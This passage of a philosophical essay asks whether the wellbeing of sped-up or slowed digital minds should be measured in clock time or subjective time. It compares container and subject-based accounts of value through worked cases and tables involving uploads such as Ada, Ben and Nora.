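Most of these losses are instrumental, since a patient enough upload could keep its friends. But friendship may also consist partly of going through things together. When Leo is ill for a week, Nora lives through 19 years before he recovers, so she can't share that week with him in any ordinary sense. If sharing experiences is part of friendship, the difference in speed makes their friendship worse in itself, however patient they both are.

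### The order of events in a life

Many people think that a life's value also depends on how its parts fit together. The philosopher David Velleman defends this view in an essay also called *Well-Being and Time*. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. Even if the wellbeing at each moment adds up to the same total in both lives, most people would think the improving life was better.

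Velleman thinks the value of good events depends partly on how they connect to the rest of a life, and that they don't count for more just because they come later. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably be indifferent. He would care much more whether the success was the culmination of a slow climb or the prelude to a sudden fall. Winning an election after years of struggle makes the struggle worthwhile, whereas winning the lottery makes it unnecessary, even if both leave him equally well off from then on.

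A uniform change of speed keeps the events of a life in the same order, with the same causes, and each stage takes up the same fraction of the life. An uneven change alters those fractions as measured by the clock, but not the order of events. Subjective time only moves forward, so no change of speed can turn a life that gets worse into one that gets better.

Suppose someone in a closed simulation has 40 bad subjective years, each with a value of −1, followed by 40 good ones, each with a value of +1.

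| Speed | Clock-time total | Subjective-time total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times normal throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times normal in the bad years only | −4 + 40 = +36 | 0 |
| Ten times normal in the good years only | −40 + 4 = −36 | 0 |

The person's life story is the same in every row. Speeding up the bad years shortens them on the outside clock but doesn't redeem them in Velleman's sense. He thinks a person can redeem a misfortune by learning from it, which gives it a useful place in their life story. Learning just as much from an encyclopedia would only compensate for the misfortune. How fast the bad years pass outside doesn't affect whether the simulated person learns from them.

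Some philosophers doubt that a life's story matters in its own right. The chapter that endorses Plato's view of lasting goods holds that narrative affects how well a life goes only when it affects the person's experience, and that we should otherwise add up the good and subtract the bad. On that view, an uneven speedup matters only by changing the totals, so we again have to choose between the two columns. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) also says the part of the thesis that most needs explanation and support is the claim that narrative structure contributes distinctively to welfare.

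If narrative does matter, a change of speed can still disrupt it when a person's story involves someone running at a different speed. Velleman describes ten troubled years of marriage that eventually lead to happiness. He thinks this makes for a better life than divorcing after those ten years and finding equal happiness with someone else, because in the first case the bad years become the foundation of the good ones. If the wife slows herself to a tenth of her husband's speed when the trouble starts, he spends ten years trying to repair the marriage, while she lives through only one and has little time to help. Any happiness that follows is his reward for a decade of effort, but for her it is mostly luck.

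## Whether the cases favour subject-based accounts of wellbeing

A change of speed affects some goods much more than others. In an outline for the thesis that became *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish claims that this pattern supports thinking about wellbeing by starting from the subjects who matter and asking how much good happens to them. The alternative is to start from the good itself and treat subjects as the places where we find it. Kalish thinks that the first approach naturally explains why speed matters where it does, and that the second has trouble explaining it.

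### People as containers of value

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) discusses the charge that some moral theories treat people as "the mere containers or producers of value". Critics usually bring this charge against total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Parfit quotes Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. Mackay thought that justice requires choosing the beings who are best at turning resources into happiness, just as an engineer chooses the most efficient boilers.

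According to Parfit, the philosopher Jan Narveson held that happiness is good because it is good for people, and rejected the view that people's existence is good because their lives contain happiness. Narveson concluded that we have a moral reason to make people happy but no such reason to create happy people.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, makes the related complaint that maximising theories make the bearers of value dispensable. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. Kalish illustrates the complaint with the extreme case of killing someone while bringing an equally well-off baby into existence. Total wellbeing might stay the same, but most people would not be indifferent. Status quo bias, a tendency to prefer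 whatever we already have, may explain some of our attachment to existing things, but it is hard to believe that it fully explains our objection to the killing.

Kalish calls the two approaches the container view and the subject view. On the container view, we first decide what is valuable, such as pleasure, and then find out how much of it there is. Dividing the total between people is a convenience, like measuring water in buckets. On the subject view, we start with who matters and then ask what is good or bad for them. Someone who takes this view can still hold that knowledge is good for a subject whether or not the subject cares about it, so wellbeing need not depend on the subject's own attitudes.

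A utilitarian can also start from subjects. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, points out that the formula for total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is incomplete because it leaves open whether we are adding up personal good, which is good for somebody, or impersonal good, which makes the world better. Bader thinks impersonal versions are wrong to value happiness for making the world better rather than for making people's lives go well. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, argues that only crude forms of utilitarianism treat people as receptacles for value, and proposes a "token-pluralistic" form, on which each person's wellbeing is a separate good. The same sum is therefore compatible with either approach, which is a problem for Kalish's argument.

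### From subjects to a formula

Kalish's starting point is that the world seems to go into slow motion only when the processes that perceive it speed up, and not when your mind merely races. Kalish finds it natural to say that the thoughts you are having speed up in a racing mind, while the thoughts that are you speed up when the world goes into slow motion. The proposal then goes as follows:

1. The subject is the stream of mental processes that does the perceiving.
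2. Wellbeing is good or bad happening to a subject, so we should measure it per unit of subject, not per unit of time.
3. Let T(t) be how much of the perceiving stream has run by clock time *t*. In a very short stretch of clock time *dt*, the stream advances by dT = T′(t) *dt*.
4. If the experience has intensity E(t), the good or bad that happens to the subject in that stretch is E(t) dT.
5. Adding up all the stretches gives ∫ E dT = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt.

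Kalish's account gives the subjective-time total. Suppose an upload running at four times normal speed is in pain for one clock minute, at an intensity of 3 per minute. The perceiving stream advances by four minutes, so the total is 12, compared with 3 on the clock-time view. The pain is no more intense than at normal speed, but on Kalish's account it happens to four times as much of the upload.

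One problem is that "happening to" has two meanings. An email happens to a spam filter in the sense that the filter processes it, but nothing is good or bad for the filter. A misfortune happens to a person in the sense that it makes that person's life worse. Kalish admits that the argument would be invalid if it confused these meanings, but thinks they are connected. Happiness, relationships and satisfied preferences seem important partly because they matter to somebody, and Kalish thinks we can't fully describe how they matter without mentioning the processes through which they affect that person.

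Step 2 also needs more support. Even if the subject is the perceiving stream, we don't have to measure a pain by how far the stream advances during it. A runner and a walker who are both out in the rain for an hour each get an hour of rain, although the runner covers twice the distance. A subject-based account could similarly measure pain by how long the subject is in it. Mogensen defines clock duration by an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer, so even this measure is tied to a particular subject.

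Another difficulty is what T measures. Kalish describes subjective time as the rate of the perceiving stream relative to the stimuli that reach it. In a closed simulation, the stimuli speed up along with the mind, so this relative rate never changes. If T′(t) were this rate, it would be 1 at every speed, and the formula would give the clock-time total. The account would then imply that Simone's fast copies have much less pleasure than she did, which defenders of subjective time want to deny. To avoid this, T has to measure the stream against the clock, as it does in step 3. But then the extra weight comes from how fast the whole mind runs, whether or not the world looks slow to it. The contrast with a racing mind, which made the proposal attractive, therefore supports it much less.

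### How the verdicts compare

Kalish claims in an outline that, on inspection, the effects of speed on different goods match our intuitions. The choice of account matters most for hedonism. Only some parts of preference satisfaction are sensitive to subjective time, and some achievements in the outside world aren't sensitive to it at all.

The table tests this by comparing a mind running at double speed with the same mind running at normal speed. It assumes that the container account uses clock time, as Kalish thinks it most naturally would. "Timed" goods count for more the longer they last, while "counted" goods do not. The friends in the table run at the same speed as each other.

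| Good | Replay: container | Replay: subject-based | Same clock time: container | Same clock time: subject-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | Half | Same | Same | Double |
| Lasting desires, timed | Half | Same | Same | Double |
| Passing desires, counted | Same | Same | About double | About double |
| Theorems | Same | Same | About double | About double |
| Bonsai trees in the outside world | No exact replay | No exact replay | Same | Same |
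| Knowledge, timed | Half | Same | Same | Double |
| Friendship, timed | Half | Same | Same | Double |
| Shape of a life | Same | Same | Depends on the extra events | Depends on the extra events |

The accounts differ only about timed goods, where they differ exactly as clock time and subjective time do. The cases of theorems, bonsai trees and passing desires therefore can't support one account over the other. Both accounts imply, for example, that speed doesn't affect the value of a theorem in a replay.

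For pleasure and pain, the subject-based column fits many people's reactions to Simone's copies and to Lee's choice between two sessions of pain. It fits less well when a mind interacts with an outside world that doesn't speed up or slow down with it. Weighting by speed makes a friend's good health worth more to Omar the faster he runs, and makes Nora's friendship with Leo worth far more to her than to him. A subject-based account can avoid these results by counting the desire or the conversations instead of measuring how long they last. But then the intuitive verdict comes from the choice to count, which a container account can also make.

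Kalish is more hesitant in the thesis than in the outline, saying it is unclear how a container account should treat most goods other than pleasure. Kalish does suggest that countable goods might be a guide to the rest. If a replay has as many achievements as the original, perhaps it also has as much of the other goods.

This suggestion has some force. Suppose an evening's enjoyment consists of laughing at 50 jokes. A replay at double speed has all 50, so it seems just as enjoyable. If we divide the evening into 5,000 tiny amusements, the replay still has them all, and they start to look like continuous pleasure. It would be odd if the replay suddenly became half as good once the pleasure was perfectly smooth. However, this is an argument for measuring pleasure in subjective time, and it works equally well for someone who thinks of the evening as a container.

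### A container account that counts speed

Kalish grants that a container account can use the speed-weighted formula. It could hold that the valuable thing in the world is E(t)T′(t), and that people are just where it occurs. It would then give the same verdict as the subject-based account in every row of the table. Kalish objects that this would be "ad hoc and unnatural", because the reason for including T′(t) was that it measures the subject to whom the good happens. The dispute is therefore over which account better explains the verdicts.

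A container account does seem to have an explanation, though, and Kalish supplies much of it. If an upload's brain produces twice as much pain in an hour when it runs twice as fast, anyone measuring how much pain there is in the world should count twice as much pain for that hour, and they don't need a theory of subjects to do so. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that we measure an experience's duration by clock time multiplied by processing speed doesn't mention subjects.

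Kalish's own argument that a fast brain produces more experience is based on how we measure physical processes. Suppose a brain processes 10 molecules of a hormone per second for 10 minutes, and each molecule takes half a second. It processes 6,000 molecules in total, with five in progress at any moment. If everything slows to half speed, the brain processes five molecules per second for 20 minutes, and each takes a full second. Five are still in progress at any moment, and the total is still 6,000.

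| | Normal speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 600 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Molecules in progress at any moment | 5 | 5 |
| Molecules processed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Molecules in progress × seconds | 3,000 | 6,000 |

We would use the third row to find how much hormone the brain had used. Nobody would say that the slow brain had used twice as much just because each molecule was there for longer. But Kalish points out that the clock-time view measures experience as in the last row. Kalish thinks this is a choice about how to measure experience, and that experience doesn't come already divided into clock moments.

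Water in a pipe gives the formula its shape. The volume that flows past a point is

∫ A x′(t) dt,

where A is the area of the pipe's cross-section and x′(t) is the speed of the water. If the area is 2 square centimetres and the water moves at 3 centimetres per second, 60 cubic centimetres pass in ten seconds. At double the speed, the same volume passes in five seconds. Replacing the area with the intensity of an experience, and the speed of the water with the speed of the mind, gives the subjective-time total.

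We don't measure everything the way we measure hormones and water, though the analogy is appealing. For example, we can count a hotel's guests by how many arrive or by how many nights they stay. If pain is more like arrivals, a slow brain has no more of it than a faster one, but if pain is more like nights stayed, the slow brain has more. We can't discover which comparison is right by looking at other physical processes, because we measure them in both ways.

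Kalish raises another doubt, which is that how happy someone is at a given moment seems more like what is flowing through a pipe than like the pipe's width. A pipe full of oil doesn't carry a larger amount than a pipe full of water. We would therefore need a separate measure of the amount of consciousness, and it is unclear whether a single moment of experience has such an amount. Kalish also worries that measuring experience by the processes behind it may overlook how different consciousness seems from everything else.

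If the argument from hormones works, the world contains more pain when a mind in pain runs faster for the same clock time. Kalish is attracted to this conclusion, but it removes much of the reason for preferring a subject-based account, because a container account no longer needs an ad hoc weight. If the argument fails, defenders of a subject-based account still need a reason to measure good per unit of subject. So the cases seem to support subjective time, if anything, and to leave open whether we should start from subjects.

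Parfit made a similar point in population ethics. Narveson had hoped that explaining morality in terms of what is good for people would let us reject the view that more happiness is always better. Parfit showed that if causing someone to exist can benefit them, we can restate that view as the claim that it is better if people benefit more. The restated principle ranks outcomes the same way, but we can no longer object that it treats people as containers for happiness.

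### One fast mind or two at normal speed

We might separate the accounts with a case where the amount of good stays the same but the number of subjects changes. Suppose a computer can run either one upload, Ada, at double speed for an hour, or two uploads, Ada and Ben, at normal speed for an hour. Each enjoys a steady pleasure with an intensity of 1 per minute while running.

| | Ada at double speed | Ada and Ben at normal speed |
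|---|---|---|
| Clock-time total | 60 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Subjective-time total | 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Ada's share in subjective time | 120 | 60 |

If we measure wellbeing by clock time, running both uploads is twice as good as running one of them twice as fast. On a container account that weights by speed, the two options are equally good, because it makes no difference whether one mind contains 120 units of pleasure or two minds contain 60 each.

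A subject-based account may imply the same thing. Parfit observes that two people who each get 40 extra years of life receive a greater benefit together than a third person who gets 50 extra years of the same quality. His comparison adds up benefits to people. Adding up Ada's and Ben's benefits in subjective time also gives 120 for either option.

Others who start from subjects would refuse to add the benefits in this way, at least if Ben's existence depends on the operators' choice to run him. If Narveson is right, creating Ben is morally neutral, so the operators should run Ada at double speed and give her the extra 60 units. Bader would say that an outcome with one person and an outcome with two can't be compared in terms of what is good for people. Comparing them would require that existing be better or worse for Ben than never existing, a claim Bader thinks has serious metaphysical problems.

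The case therefore distinguishes some subject-based accounts from a speed-weighted container account and from each other, but it doesn't need a difference in speed to do so. Suppose that both uploads always run at normal speed, and that the operators can run either Ada for two hours or Ada and Ben for one hour each. Subjective time again totals 120 minutes in both options, and Parfit's principle, Narveson's view and Bader's view have the same implications as before. Any intuition that favours Ada's extra hour, or Ben's existence, would be evidence about the ethics of creating people, and we could have it without considering fast minds.

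If Ben already exists, however, and the operators will pause him for the hour to make room for a faster Ada, it seems unfair to give Ada all the pleasure. If the pleasure were a pain, it would also seem worse to make one upload suffer for two subjective hours than to make two suffer for one hour each. A container account can accommodate these reactions, even though they look like a concern for subjects. As Bader notes, an impersonal theory can include a concern for how wellbeing is distributed by giving extra weight to some people's gains and losses.

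Cohen's objection suggests a better test. Suppose Ada is halfway through a pleasant day when the operators delete her and start a new upload, who enjoys the second half as much as Ada would have. The amount of pleasure is the same as if Ada had continued, whether we measure it in clock time or subjective time. Someone who still thinks this is a terrible thing to do to Ada has a reason to favour a subject-based account, though again, it would be just as terrible at any speed.

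The comparison between Ada and Ben also shows something odd about measuring "amounts of subject". On Kalish's account, a pleasure that lasts one clock hour happens to twice as much subject when Ada runs at double speed as when she runs at normal speed. Yet there is only one Ada at either speed, and Narveson and Cohen care about subjects as individuals, which we count. Kalish can reply that the amount is a length of one subject's life, just as a longer river is still one river. That seems right, but an increment of subject then looks very much like a unit of time. Calling it a quantity of subject may not add much to the claim that we should measure wellbeing in subjective time.

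### Whether we are our thoughts or our feelings

Kalish reports that Mogensen's main worry in discussion was that the proposal might identify the wrong thing as the subject. If we had to choose between being our thoughts and being our feelings, it isn't obvious that we should choose our thoughts. Pleasure, pain, love and our immediate reactions to beauty or horror are all feelings, and much of what we care about seems to depend on them. Kalish adds that a machine with thoughts but no consciousness seems hollow, and that feelings might be the only things that happen to themselves.

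Kriegel describes a case that strengthens this worry in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*. God tells you that in 24 hours you will become a "zombie", a being that functions just as you do but has no experiences. To make up for this, you will live for 900 years, become enormously rich and achieve many of your goals. Kriegel expects you to be very disappointed, since none of it would do you any good. Yet the zombie would have all the processes that Kalish identifies with the subject. If those processes were enough for wellbeing, it would be hard to explain why nothing could be good or bad for the zombie.

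The formula gives the right answer here. A zombie feels nothing, so E(t) and the total are both zero at any speed. But the example suggests that the perceiving processes, described only by what they do, are at most part of the subject whose wellbeing we are measuring, or something that runs alongside it.

Thinking still seems to matter a great deal to our wellbeing. In *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, Lennon imagines that you suddenly lose all conscious thought while at a dinner party with close friends. You can still taste the wine and see the room, but your wellbeing surely falls because you no longer have the experience of understanding a joke or following the conversation.

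Lennon argues that conscious thought matters because it expands the range of things we can want or enjoy, to include friendship, humour and intellectual achievement. It also expands the range of things that can make us miserable, such as the end of a friendship. Lennon rejects the view that conscious thought is good for us in itself by describing Kim, whose whole conscious life consists of random numerals running through her head. Kim has no desires, pleasures or pains, and takes no interest in the numerals. Her life doesn't seem to be going well.

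This makes it harder to defend Kalish's proposal by pointing out how much thinking contributes to wellbeing. If Lennon is right, thought contributes by giving us more to feel good or bad about. Doubling the speed of Kim's mind would send twice as many numerals through it each clock hour, but it still wouldn't benefit her. A person with a toothache already has something to feel bad about, and it isn't clear why the toothache should count for more because more thought accompanies it. Lennon's cases don't refute the proposal, since Kim's E(t) is also zero, but they give us no reason to treat thought as the subject.

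Kalish considers two ways to avoid this problem. One appeals to higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a feeling is conscious only if the mind is in some way aware of having it. If these theories are right, feelings are harder to separate from thoughts, because every conscious feeling depends on something like a thought about it. The same thought might then produce the same amount of feeling at any speed. But someone who measures feeling by clock time can accept these theories and still add up the moments when the person is aware of a pain. Kalish is unsure whether such theories help.

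The other option is to accept that we are our feelings and use the comparison with hormones and water to argue that feelings also have a rate. If the argument works, we don't have to choose thoughts over feelings, because the whole of a conscious mind runs faster or slower together. But the proposal began with two streams, an experience and the subject it happens to, and this argument leaves only one. We could then say either that more feeling happens to the subject in a clock hour or just that there is more feeling, and the cases don't seem to favour either description.

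### Whether there are any unified subjects

A subject-based account also seems to need subjects, and many philosophers, and Kalish, doubt that there are any in the required sense. Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists only in how the person's experiences, memories and body are connected. Even at a single time, a mind may not be one thing. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, each half seems able to act partly on its own. Kalish infers that a brain contains many conscious parts that interact, and that there is no sharp fact about how many minds it has.

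Kalish answers in an outline that we don't need unified subjects to make sense of what is good for someone. Satisfying a preference is good for whoever has it, and people plainly have preferences even if there is no deep fact about what a person is. A pain could belong to someone for the same reason a preference does. The proposal requires only a perceiving process that deals with a given stimulus, and we can identify one without finding a subject that lasts a lifetime.

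This answer is reasonable, but it runs into a problem if a mind contains many perceiving processes, because they could run at different speeds. Suppose engineers double the speed of an upload's vision but not of its sense of touch, and the upload has a pain in its hand for one clock minute. The pain counts as one minute if we measure by touch and two if we measure by vision, and the upload as a whole may have no single speed. Kalish would go by a particular set of conscious processes, but doesn't say exactly which. The problem doesn't arise when everything in a simulation speeds up together, so it is less serious for the simplest uploads than for animals or for AI systems with unfamiliar designs.

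This answer is also in tension with the reason for starting from subjects. Cohen and Narveson object to treating people as replaceable, and their objection is strongest if people are distinct individuals who last over time. A short-lived process that handles a stimulus seems much less like someone we could cherish. If the formula requires only such processes, a subject-based account of speed may have little in common with the moral view that made subjects seem important.

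Kalish also sees a practical danger in deciding who matters before asking about their wellbeing, since we may then use philosophy to justify a prejudice about who counts. Under a container account, we avoid this by looking for pleasure and pain wherever they occur. This is a significant advantage when the minds are as unfamiliar as sped-up simulations, though a careful subject-based account could presumably include every being that can suffer.

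### How much weight the intuitions can bear

Someone who measures wellbeing by clock time can object that valuing the arcade game that packs decades into minutes is like trusting implanted memories of a long life. Kalish takes this objection seriously because we don't normally let later judgments determine what earlier moments were worth. For example, people who became parents very young may be unable to regret it because they love their child, even if it made their lives harder overall.

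The speed-weighted formula does distinguish compressed decades from implanted memories of decades. A player with implanted memories has a mind running at normal speed, so T′(t) is 1 throughout, however long the player believes the game has lasted. In the compressed game, T′(t) is about a million. The mind's speed is a fact about it at the time and doesn't depend on what anyone remembers. Like a car's speed, it is real even though we can't find it by looking at a single instant in isolation. The objection still has some force, because the difference in speed doesn't by itself show that speed matters to wellbeing.

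Kalish once hoped to answer this by imagining living through every life in turn. If you knew you would live Simone's life and then a fast copy's, you would presumably care about both equally. But Kalish came to think that this leaves the question open, because we should trust your choice only if it is prudent, and to know that we would first need to know whether it is prudent to care about subjective time.

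Reflective equilibrium, the method of fitting principles and judgments together, offers more modest support. Kalish relies on it in the outline, but in the thesis is less drawn to the method and more inclined to admit to caring about subjective time without having a principle behind it. Under this method, these cases alone can't favour the subject-based account, because a speed-weighted container account fits the same judgments and so gains the same support. To choose between the accounts, we would have to ask which fits better with our other beliefs, including those about killing, replacing and creating people.

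It is also unclear how widely people share the judgments about speed. Mogensen doesn't cite a survey for the common reaction to Simone's copies. Kalish relies mainly on personal reactions and on conversations with people already interested in the question. Many of them had thought about utilitarianism or digital minds before, so their intuitions may not be typical.

A useful survey would probably avoid arcades and million-fold speedups. It could describe a steady ache that lasts an hour at normal speed, and ask whether the same ache is better, worse or equally bad when the brain runs at double speed and the ache lasts half an hour. The survey would need to state that the ache is no more intense at double speed, and check that people hadn't imagined it wearing the sufferer down. The answers would be some evidence about whether to measure pain by clock time or subjective time. To test whether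 people think of wellbeing as something that happens to subjects, researchers would do better to ask about replacing Ada with an equally happy upload, and could omit her speed.
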